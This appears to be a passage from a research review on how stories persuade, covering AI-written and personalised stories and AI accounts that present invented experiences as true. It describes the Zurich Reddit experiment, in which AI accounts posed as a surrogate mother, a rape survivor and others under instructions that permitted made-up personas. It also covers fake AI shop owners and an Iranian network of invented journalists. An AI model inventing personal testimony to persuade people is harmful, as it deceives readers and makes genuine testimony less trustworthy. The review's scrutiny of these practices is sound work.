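This correlation cannot show that the stories changed anyone's mind, because the commenters chose when to tell them. Stories may be more common on topics where people are easier to persuade, and the analysis did not adjust for topic. For example, one poster argued that "be yourself" is useless advice, and gave a delta to someone who described how the advice had finally helped on dates. People often have personal experience to share about dating, and their opinions about dating advice may be easier to change than their opinions about taxes or abortion. People with relevant experience may also know more, so their comments might have succeeded as plain arguments too. And commenters may save their stories for posters who already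 seem willing to listen. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to make the same point to similar posters, choosing at random which of them also get a story.

Clear characters and an ordered sequence of events are close to the definition of a story, yet they were associated with only 3% and 6% higher odds of success. Curiosity, meaning that a comment leaves readers wondering about missing details of past events, was associated with 82% higher odds. Comments on the forum may therefore succeed by holding readers' interest, which good writing can do without telling a story. Two earlier studies of ChangeMyView, one by Nabhani's own group, found weaker or more limited links between stories and success, so the result evidently depends on how researchers measure a story.

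### Failures and reversals

*These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) reports the two *X-Files* experiments that found no persuasion. In the first, 41 people rated statements about conspiracies before watching a 44-minute episode, and 37 rated them afterward. One statement was that Western governments would carry out assassinations to protect some secrets. The second experiment had 166 participants.

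Adornetti suspected that the groups had differed from the start, but people in the first experiment were assigned to groups by the last digit of their phone numbers, which makes a large initial difference unlikely. The small sample is a bigger weakness. The first experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, the average for beliefs in Braddock and Dillard's review. When Nera and colleagues combined both experiments, they found strong evidence against an increase in conspiracy beliefs. People who were already inclined to see conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, so this kind of fiction may attract people who already believe in conspiracies without persuading others to believe in them.

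Nera and colleagues also describe an experiment by Michael Slater's team with two dramas on political subjects. An episode of *Law & Order* increased support for the death penalty, and viewers' ideology no longer predicted their position on it. A film sympathetic to gay marriage had no such effect. Slater's team suggested that viewers were harder to persuade about gay marriage because it was so prominent in American politics at the time. If so, stories may persuade least on the issues that dominate a campaign, although two dramas are weak evidence for this.

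Corrections of false claims have also had mixed results when written as stories. According to Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, the experiments that found no benefit used short fact-checks like those on social media, which may be too brief for readers to become absorbed in a plot. The experiments that found a benefit often compared the story with no correction at all. Those comparisons show that correcting people helps, but a plain correction might have worked just as well.

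The same story can affect different people differently. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) tested the same material on three samples and found a different pattern of effects on absorption and counterarguing each time. One successful experiment is therefore weak evidence that a story will work elsewhere.

Failed experiments may also be missing from the record, because journals are more likely to publish ones that worked. If that happened often, small studies would report larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Rahmani and colleagues, who also searched for unpublished theses, found no sign of this pattern in 377 results. Oschatz and Marker found no sign of it either, though with only 14 studies their test could easily have missed it. Such tests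 cannot detect every kind of selective reporting. For example, a researcher who measures five outcomes and reports only the two that changed can inflate the average effect in large and small studies alike.

### When stories work best

Stories seem most effective at reducing prejudice. In Rahmani and colleagues' review, they reduced prejudice against groups such as migrants and people with HIV more than they changed other outcomes, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This fits the canvassing experiments, and hearing about one person's life plausibly helps most when people know little about the lives of others.

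Dramas made to educate or persuade had an average effect of 0.23, no larger than the 0.24 for dramas made to entertain. The two kinds differ in topic and setting, so this is not a fair comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that stories must be made to educate or persuade in order to influence people.

Some people are also more easily absorbed in stories than others. Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014) pooled 132 results from 76 articles on the subject. According to a summary on OnFiction (2014), a blog on the psychology of fiction, absorption was greater among people who knew the genre, paid close attention or were easily absorbed in general, and among women and people with more education. These results don't show who changes their mind, and Oschatz and Marker attributed very little of the advantage of stories to absorption.

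Personality can affect how strongly a particular story persuades someone. Braddock and colleagues gave 268 people either a terrorist group's narrative or an unrelated message. The narrative was more persuasive to people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to use others for one's own ends. Narcissism, psychopathic traits and everyday sadism did not have this effect.

Whether stories or numbers persuade better may depend on how much people care about the issue. Stories are usually expected to work well on people with little at stake, while those with more at stake examine the evidence. Feng and colleagues found some support for this in the titles of Chinese online videos, where numbers did better than stories when viewers were more involved. But they measured views, likes and comments, not opinions, and fewer than 1% of the 9,244 titles relied on numbers alone.

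Stories may have a larger advantage in attracting and keeping an audience than in persuading it. In several of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, people enjoyed the story more than the plain version of the same message. Outside an experiment, people might therefore be more likely to start and finish the story, including those who would avoid an open argument for the other side. A story that is no more persuasive than a leaflet could still change more minds because more people would finish it. None of the 14 head-to-head comparisons tested this, since the researchers chose what each participant would watch or hear.

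## How AI systems write stories and how readers respond

Most of the evidence on narrative persuasion comes from stories by human authors. A campaign can now use a language model to draft a story in seconds, with a different version for each household. In early experiments, readers responded to AI stories much as they did to stories by students and researchers, but they often liked a story less when they believed AI had written it.

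### From an instruction to a story

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the instruction and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. After "Rosa finishes work at", it might give "the" 40%, "ten" 20% and "midnight" 5%. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Because the picks are random, the same instruction can produce a different story each time.

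Older story programs followed explicit rules about plot. In 1928 the folklorist Vladimir Propp reduced Russian folk tales to a sequence of standard events, such as a departure, a kidnapping and a rescue, and programmers later coded similar schemes. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) explain in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* that a language model has no such rules. It learns patterns of plot from its training text, much as it learns grammar. Its sentences usually follow from one another, but the story as a whole may not be coherent, so many developers have the model write a plan first.

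A model can personalize a story when the instruction includes details about the reader. Adding that the reader is a nurse with a teenage son makes words that fit a nurse's life more probable, so Rosa may become a nurse. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that uses GPT-4.1-mini to personalize stories in stages. People fill in a form about their circumstances, which the system turns into a profile. The model then writes how an event might begin for that person, predicts how it would affect them, and joins the two into a plot. The person continues the story from its opening, and when they pause, the model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. The suggestions are sometimes wrong, and one participant got a suggestion about phoning an aunt who had died.

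### Ranking drafts by predicted response

Drafts cost very little, so a campaign can generate many and keep the best. Testing each one on readers would be slow, but a second model can predict how readers would respond. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) use this approach to control how suspense or humour rises and falls over a story. For suspense, they divided 1,733 stories into segments and had GPT-5.4-mini rate how much suspense a reader would feel in each, from 0 to 100. They then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, to predict the next segment's score from the story so far.

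Suppose Rosa has stepped onto the river road, and the trained model predicts that suspense in a human story would now reach 70. A writing model such as GPT-5.5 receives this target and writes six drafts of the next segment, which GPT-5.4-mini scores at 35, 48, 60, 68, 81 and 90. The system keeps the draft that scored 68 and moves on to the next segment. In general, if the target is *h* and draft *n* scores *r*ₙ, the system keeps the draft with the smallest |*r*ₙ − *h*|.

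With this method, the rise and fall of suspense and humour came 12% to 35% closer to the pattern in human stories than when the writing models worked alone. Without it, a writing model tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment of a comedy routine, while human comedians alternate between set-ups and punchlines. Telling the model to vary the humour or suspense did not reliably help.

The method depends on the accuracy of the scoring model's predictions. Li and colleagues showed people pairs of continuations whose scores differed by more than 20 points, and asked which was closer to the human original. The majority of five judges agreed with the model's scores in 82.5% of the suspense pairs and 72% of the humour pairs. Score differences of less than 10 points only weakly predicted how real readers would respond.

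Li and colleagues did not measure beliefs. A campaign could replace the suspense score with a prediction of how much each draft would raise support for the late bus, but that prediction would be harder to check, because measuring a change in belief requires a control group, while readers can immediately report how tense they feel. A campaign also could not assume that a more gripping draft would be more persuasive. In the Reddit comments that Nabhani and colleagues analysed, more surprise was associated with fewer changed minds.

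### AI and human versions compared

In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three experiments, with more than 2,000 people in total, using stories from earlier studies. They had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own version of each story from descriptions and materials in those studies. They correctly labelled some stories as human- or AI-written and swapped the labels on others, which let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of believing that AI had written it.

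Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality* reprints the results for each experiment:

| Experiment | Transportation: AI text compared with human text | Counterarguing: AI text compared with human text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | Lower |
| 2 | Lower | Similar |
| 3 | Similar | Lower |

Readers objected less to the AI text in two of the three experiments and were less absorbed in it in the other. The AI stories were often as persuasive as the human ones. Chu and Liu wrote in Stuff's *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (2024) that people generally found the human stories more "transporting", but only the second experiment detected that difference.

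In the first and third experiments, readers objected less to the AI text without being more absorbed in it, which fits poorly with the theory that absorption reduces objections. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent and logical writing made its stories seem true to life. That could leave readers with less to dispute even if the stories did not absorb them.

The results may depend on the particular texts, since there were only three pairs of stories. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) used 200 stories in *I, ChatGPT*. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set subject, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote stories on the same 100 subjects. Then 380 readers each read one story, and the researchers did not mention AI until the end.

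Transportation averaged 4.90 out of 7 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's. The difference is 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.41, so it could be very small. Appel and colleagues found no difference in how original, enjoyable or thought-provoking readers considered the stories, or in whether readers thought a professional had written them.

Personal pronouns such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. In a statistical analysis, pronouns accounted for most of the difference in transportation. However, Appel and colleagues did not vary the pronouns within a story, so the pronouns may only be a sign of something else, such as a more personal way of telling it. If pronouns are the cause, a campaign could easily fix this by asking the model to write in the first person, as Rosa.

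Appel and colleagues did not measure persuasion, and absorption in a story may contribute little to it. They also compared GPT-3.5 with students, so their study does not show how it would have done against professional writers.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old by late 2026, and newer models may write more absorbing stories. The evidence up to 2025 was already mixed. Appel and colleagues cite an experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction stories more than ones by graduate students. Li and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.5, but they measured suspense and humour, not beliefs.

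### What happens when readers are told

Chu and Liu's clearest result was that readers led by a label to believe that AI had written a story were less absorbed, raised more objections and ended up with beliefs further from the story's, whether AI or a person had actually written it.

Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, had already found a similar effect on absorption. They gave people short stories by human authors, such as one about a couple's last goodbye, and told some readers that an AI system had written them. In two experiments with 325 and 489 people, the AI label lowered absorption in stories about everyday life by about 0.45 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on absorption in science fiction. Messingschlager and Appel had expected a smaller effect for science fiction because everyday stories draw more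 on experiences that readers think an AI system lacks.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest body of evidence, 16 experiments with 27,491 people. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business gives the average drop as 6.2%. The researchers tried to remove the effect, for instance by giving the AI system a name and a gender, but PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that nothing worked reliably.

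A smaller experiment found no clear effect of the author label. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed people one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and credited it to a human writer, to Claude, or to no one. Among the 254 people in the analysis, ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 would be about 0.3 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss, so the result does not contradict the larger series.

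The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write. They estimated about 148 minutes for the human writer and about 6 for Claude. Readers who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, though enjoying it may have led them to give longer estimates. About 14% of the original 300 participants could not correctly identify the author afterwards, even though any label appeared directly above the story. More people would probably miss a label on a busy social media feed.

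Readers can rate a text lower and still be just as persuaded by it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages on policies such as importing drugs. Labelling the messages as AI-written did not stop them from persuading people. With stories, however, Chu and Liu found that a label weakened the effect on beliefs. One possible reason is that readers can check an argument, while a story depends more on their feeling that whoever wrote it understands what its characters go through. Nobody has confirmed this by labelling an argument and a story about the same policy in one experiment.

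*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) tested six kinds of communication with 261 people. Learning that AI was involved generally lowered readers' trust in the author, most of all in social and interpersonal writing. A campaign that has AI write in Rosa's voice might therefore lose the most trust by admitting it, and so have the most to gain by presenting her as real.

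Many readers cannot tell whether AI wrote a story unless it is labeled. Appel and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that a computer program had written the story they read. Agreement averaged 4.52 out of 7 for ChatGPT's stories and 4.23 for stories by students, a difference that could be due to chance. People who used chatbots heavily were somewhat better at telling them apart. Readers who suspected AI were also less absorbed in the story, but this may be because dull stories make readers suspect AI.

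Software is much better than readers at recognising AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models now do this as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company behind the text. The texts included short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Fable 5.2 needed only one text and no list of candidates to identify the source, although it had more trouble with models that anyone can download. A platform could therefore label many AI stories without relying on authors' honesty.

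### Stories about the reader's own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues used their As-If Machine to test whether a personalised story could make a remote policy risk feel close. In the first experiment, they randomly split 1,007 Americans into three groups. One group spent about six minutes using the system to write a story about their own lives in which cuts to science funding had left them waiting 14 months for a specialist. The second read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured, which earlier research had used to build support for science. The third used the system to write an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity.

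The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Its comparison story came from a NATO workshop. In both experiments, people then rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and gave their views on policy. The table shows how much higher the group with personalised stories scored, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
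|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy attitudes | Expert story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

The effects on closeness were almost the same for both issues, but the effect on attitudes was far larger for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because few people had firm views about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. Even on science funding, the personalised story shifted the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert story, and had almost no effect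 on the rest. If this explanation is right, such stories would be more useful in a campaign on an obscure ballot measure than in a presidential race.

Making an issue feel close may not be enough to change minds about it. Subtracting the table's rows from each other gives a rough estimate of the expert stories' effects compared with unrelated writing. The stories raised closeness by about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations, but changed attitudes by only about −0.06 and 0.13. In a statistical analysis, closeness accounted for most of the explained part of the personalised story's effect on attitudes, and absorption for little of it. But people reported closeness and attitudes in the same survey, and someone who cares about a policy may also say that it feels close.

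The effect on satellite attitudes is larger than the usual advantage of a story over other messages, but it is hard to say what caused it. The personalised group had an opening based on their own circumstances, wrote much of the story themselves and received suggestions from the model, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test these features separately. Participants also seem to have learned things that a good leaflet could have told them. Many of those who said what had worked mentioned discovering how much they relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card.

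Participants may also have persuaded themselves. They accepted only 4,068 of the model's 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more did not change their attitudes more. The model mostly supplied physical detail and events, and participants supplied the feelings. This was partly by design, because early users had objected to suggestions that described their feelings for them.

The attitude questions about satellites included whether people would vote against a candidate or ballot measure that cut security funding. These answers, combined with those to a question about opposing a politician who proposed cuts, rose by 0.41 standard deviations compared with the expert story. They are intentions stated immediately after the task, and the researchers did not check whether they lasted.

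The same system could make an invented or exaggerated danger feel personal. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people are somewhat protected because they write the story themselves, and participants in their study knew the general scenario beforehand. But whoever runs the system chooses the scenario and doesn't have to tell people about it in advance. Some participants resisted specific claims they found implausible, such as the 14-month wait, so the precise details that make a story easier to picture can also give readers something specific to doubt.

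### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 50 stories about each of 236 countries, giving it little more than a nationality and a length of 1,500 words. Most of the 11,800 stories had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions, and restores the connection by organising an event. Norwegian stories added fjords and forest spirits. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their phones forget the old dances until the heroine holds a festival. Romance was rare, and the stories softened real conflicts or left them out.

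Part of the cause may be the training that companies give a model, after it has learned to predict text, to make it more useful. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares how models continue human stories at successive stages of this training. Each stage reduced the variety of themes, emotions and style. Stories by different companies' models still differ. According to *StoryScope* (2026), GPT's stories stand out for the role of gossip and for narrators who look back from long afterwards, while Claude's stand out for ending with an epilogue or a jump forward in time.

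Sharing a plot with thousands of other stories does not necessarily weaken a story's effect, because someone who reads only one cannot tell. In the comparison by Appel and colleagues, readers' ratings varied about as much for ChatGPT's stories as for the students'. Repetition could matter more when people see many stories. If every household in town receives a leaflet with a slightly different version of Rosa's story, neighbours may compare leaflets and begin to doubt all of them.

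Stories that share a plot could also spread the same outlook. Readers may absorb what a story's events imply, and in the standard plot, communities solve their problems through tradition and goodwill. If Rosa's story followed that plot, she would hold a festival to save the late bus and the council would never have to pay for the service, which could work against the campaign. A campaign can avoid this by specifying the plot, so the risk is greater for the many people who ask for a story and accept what they get.

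It is unknown whether this changes what people believe, because Rettberg and Wigers studied stories, not readers. AI also doesn't always make what people produce more alike. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), which tested ideas rather than stories, found that people who saw many AI-generated ideas collectively produced a more varied set, though their individual ideas were no more creative. To find out whether AI stories spread one outlook, researchers would have to give people many of them over weeks or months and compare their beliefs with those of people who read as many stories by different human authors.

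## AI systems that present invented experiences as true

If a language model invents a woman named Rosa and posts on the town's message board that she walked home along the river road last night, readers may believe that a real person made that walk. Researchers tested such invented narrators on unsuspecting Reddit users in 2024 and 2025. Online shops have used them to sell boots and jewellery, and an influence campaign linked to Iran has used them to get political articles published.

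### Why it matters whether the narrator exists

Testimony is a statement that people accept because the speaker was in a position to know. A post that begins "this happened to me" is evidence because people are more likely to write it if such things happen.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that many or few late-shift workers walk home in the dark. A real resident has a 30% chance of posting about walking home in the dark if many do, and a 10% chance if few do. Seeing the post should therefore raise the reader's confidence that many do from 50% to 75%. A campaign that invents a resident will post in either case, so its post is no evidence and should leave the reader at 50%.

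Invented testimony also makes real testimony weaker evidence. If the reader had thought there was an even chance that a campaign ran the account, the post should raise their confidence only to 54%, even if Rosa is real.

Fiction can persuade without a real narrator, as with Green and Brock's story of the boy and the dog on the ice. An invented narrator might therefore persuade readers by drawing them into a story, even if they know the narrator isn't real. If they are deceived into thinking the narrator is real, the story might also persuade them because it looks like evidence.

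### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters award a delta to a comment that changes their mind. The forum had almost 4 million users, and neither they nor the moderators knew about the experiment. The researchers have stayed anonymous. They described their method and results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

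Their system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

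Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes the instructions that the team had planned to give the models. These prohibited lying about "facts and real events" but allowed a model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences", which readers would take for real events. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the instructions also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

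One account claimed to have been a surrogate mother and argued against a ban on paid surrogacy. Another claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose parents had emigrated from El Salvador. It wrote that her relatives had never voted Republican, yet nearly all of them favoured strict immigration control. The family was invented, so the story gave readers no evidence of how immigrants see the issue. Other accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

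The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 of them, after discarding those that had since been deleted.

| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The human figure covers only direct replies to a post, but it includes any delta awarded in the discussion below them. Because many people comment casually, the researchers also compared the AI accounts with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised AI accounts did better than 98% of the users in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before then.

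Personalisation made little visible difference, with a gap of only one point. With about 160 posts in each condition, the margin of error on that gap is about eight points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or drawback.

The Decoder reports a higher total of 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas, or about 8%. That rate is lower than the one in the main results but still almost three times the human rate. It may be lower partly because the total includes comments on deleted posts. Discarding more than half the posts could have inflated the main results if people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts.

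### How the experiment came out

The researchers reported that no user had said they suspected the comments were written by AI. They told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, although 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the company did not know about the experiment while it was running.

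On 26 April, the moderators told the forum about the experiment in a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). They said they would have refused permission if asked. They also complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. They wanted an apology and asked the university to advise against publication.

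The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that the forum was an ethical setting because its users ask for arguments against their own views. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, but it considered the risks minimal and at first defended publication.

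Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university then said the researchers would not publish their results.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the Reddit forum could serve its purpose if they did not. One reader commented that the author's identity shouldn't matter, because the words had the effect and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. That is a fair point about arguments, which readers can check for themselves. But a pseudonym hides only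 a person's name, so readers still assume that somebody had the experience described, which is false when the narrator is invented.

The moderators also thought the experiment unnecessary, noting that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The main strength of the Zurich design was that it could measure how posters respond when a stranger challenges their view in an ordinary discussion, which a test on downloaded discussions cannot do.

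### Did the invented experiences make the difference?

The experiment cannot show whether the invented experiences helped, because the researchers never compared otherwise similar comments with and without them. Willison points out that the high success rates might show only that debaters, human or machine, who can make things up do better than those who stick to the truth. The AI accounts had other advantages, such as 16 attempts at every reply.

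A cleaner experiment would give people who had agreed to take part the same reply with or without the invented experience, and would tell some of those who read the experience that it was made up. That would separate the effect of the story from the effect of believing it.

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify all 1,532 of them.

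| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the poster | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnicity | 42.9% |

Invented experience was evidently common, but appeals to outside sources were even more common. Both were much rarer in earlier samples of human comments on the forum. The AI accounts' success could therefore have come from sources, invented experience, both or neither. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments that claimed experience earned more deltas. The figure for experience may also be less reliable than it looks, because their most thorough checks were on a different set of labels.

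Evidence about stories in general suggests that the story form alone would not explain such a large gap. Nabhani and colleagues found that story-like comments on the same forum had 57% higher odds of success. Even if the stories caused all of that difference, they would raise a success rate of 2.7% only to about 4.2%. But an experience invented to fit the argument may persuade better than a true one that a person happens to have.

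The results may not apply far beyond the forum. Its users, unlike most voters, come to have their views challenged. A delta can mark even a small change of mind, and the researchers did not check later whether the change lasted. They never published a full paper, and the abstract leaves some questions open, such as whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts.

### Henry's last pair of boots

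The ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, upheld a complaint against an online shop called Henry's Boots, the law firm Osborne Clarke reports. The ASA understood that the shop's pictures of its owner, Henry, at work were AI-generated and that he did not exist. In November 2024, the shop had advertised leather boots that Henry had supposedly spent more than 30 years making by hand. A message in his name said he was closing his workshop with "a mix of pride and nostalgia" and offered discounts of up to 80% in a farewell sale. The shop's terms and conditions gave the company's details only "on request".

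The story of a craftsman's retirement makes a suspiciously low price for handmade boots seem reasonable. It also gives buyers a reason to hurry and someone to feel sorry for.

Other shops have invented family owners. The website of C'est La Vie featured Eileen and Patrick, a couple who had supposedly run a jewellery shop in Birmingham for nearly three decades. According to iAfrica, overseas sellers were using AI-generated images and made-up histories to pass off cheap goods from Asia as the stock of small British businesses. Such claims are sometimes easy to check. *Shoppers lured in by bogus fashion boutique*, from the consumer group Which?, describes a shop that claimed more than 30 years of service on a website registered only a month earlier.

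People do buy from shops that use these stories, but nobody knows how many sales the stories cause. Croydon Trading Standards' *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping* mentions hundreds of reviews from dissatisfied customers of Mabel & Daisy, another of these shops. In the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*, Deanna Newman, who runs a real business called C'est la vie Jewellery in Canada, says she regularly gets calls from people who bought from the fake one. Some callers may have bought because of the couple's story, and others because of the photographs or the discount.

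The practice continues. In November 2026, Truth in Advertising's *George's Caps* warned American shoppers about another supposed closing-down sale that used AI.

### Seven journalists

Political campaigns can invent authors in the same way. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed a network in Iran that had placed articles under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, starting in July 2025. Most were about the conflict between Iran and the United States.

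The network used ChatGPT mainly to edit and promote its articles. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that its operators submitted drafts, asked ChatGPT to adapt them to a particular outlet's guidelines and had it write the email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for one of the journalists, "Michael Harrison", who had accounts on several social networks. An editor who looked him up would have found a profile and earlier articles. *Erfundene Journalisten* (Iran Journal, 2026) notes that his name had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The network's latest known article appeared in October.

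A column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida, through an organisation called PeaceVoice. The publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was, because PeaceVoice had supplied the paper with articles for years. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception and tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

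These articles were mostly arguments, and Mina points out that their claims were not necessarily false. Readers could judge the case against the war on its merits, but they might give it more weight because it seemed to come from a worried fellow citizen, who was invented. The false names may have mattered most to editors, who would probably have rejected the same column from an anonymous operator in Iran.

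Nobody has measured whether the articles changed any reader's opinion. The network also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The articles probably reached more people, since one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the follower count doesn't show how many of them read an article. OpenAI's investigators thought the operation closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

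## Stories, facts and framing in political messages from AI

Most experiments on political persuasion by AI have tested arguments. A few have tested AI-written accounts of events. In one large series, researchers told some chatbots to persuade with stories and others with facts. The storytelling chatbots changed opinions about as much as chatbots given no set strategy, but less than those told to use facts.

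### Stories from the other side

In *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?*, 321 college students listened to five AI-generated civic stories, and their attitudes towards people on the other political side improved. Emotional identification with protagonists from that side helped explain the improvement, but identification with protagonists from the students' own side did not.

It is less clear whether the stories caused the improvement. The researchers randomly gave some students versions with more descriptive and emotive language, and these students' attitudes changed no more than the control group's. If vivid images drove persuasion, the richer language should have helped, so this result is also weak evidence against that idea. The overall improvement is an association, and students who guessed the purpose of the stories may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

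A second experiment, in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, grew out of a real dispute over school zones. An American school district with about 50,000 students was redrawing its zones and had collected thousands of comments from parents, students and staff. A language model combined quotes from three to five people into each story, told by a single first-person narrator. The district published 124 of these stories, with links to the original comments.

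One parent objected, "we've just created an avatar parent". The links were meant to guard against this problem, but visitors used them in only 12% of active sessions. When the researchers checked 20 stories, they judged the citations correct 55% of the time.

In the experiment, 198 parents from across the country each read four texts about school zones. One group read stories focused on experience, another read stories focused on opinion, a third read a mixture, and a fourth read lightly edited comments. Parents who read the experience stories averaged 3.72 out of 5 for respect for the people behind the stories and 3.64 for trust, compared with 3.29 and 3.26 for those who read the opinion stories. The kind of text made no detectable difference to parents' positions on zoning in their own districts.

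This experiment is weak evidence that stories cannot change positions. Each parent read two stories in favour of new zones and two against, so even persuasive stories could have cancelled each other out. With about 50 parents in each group, it could also have been too small to detect a small effect.

### One strike, four accounts

An AI system can also influence people who only want to learn about past events. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the student protests of 1968, in which the Third World Liberation Front demanded courses on the history and culture of students of colour.

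Each person read either summaries from Wikipedia or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All versions were factually accurate, so the experiment tested framing, meaning what an account emphasises and how it describes events. It did not compare stories with arguments.

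Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Higher scores mean more liberal opinions.

| Version | Average opinion, 1 to 5 | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
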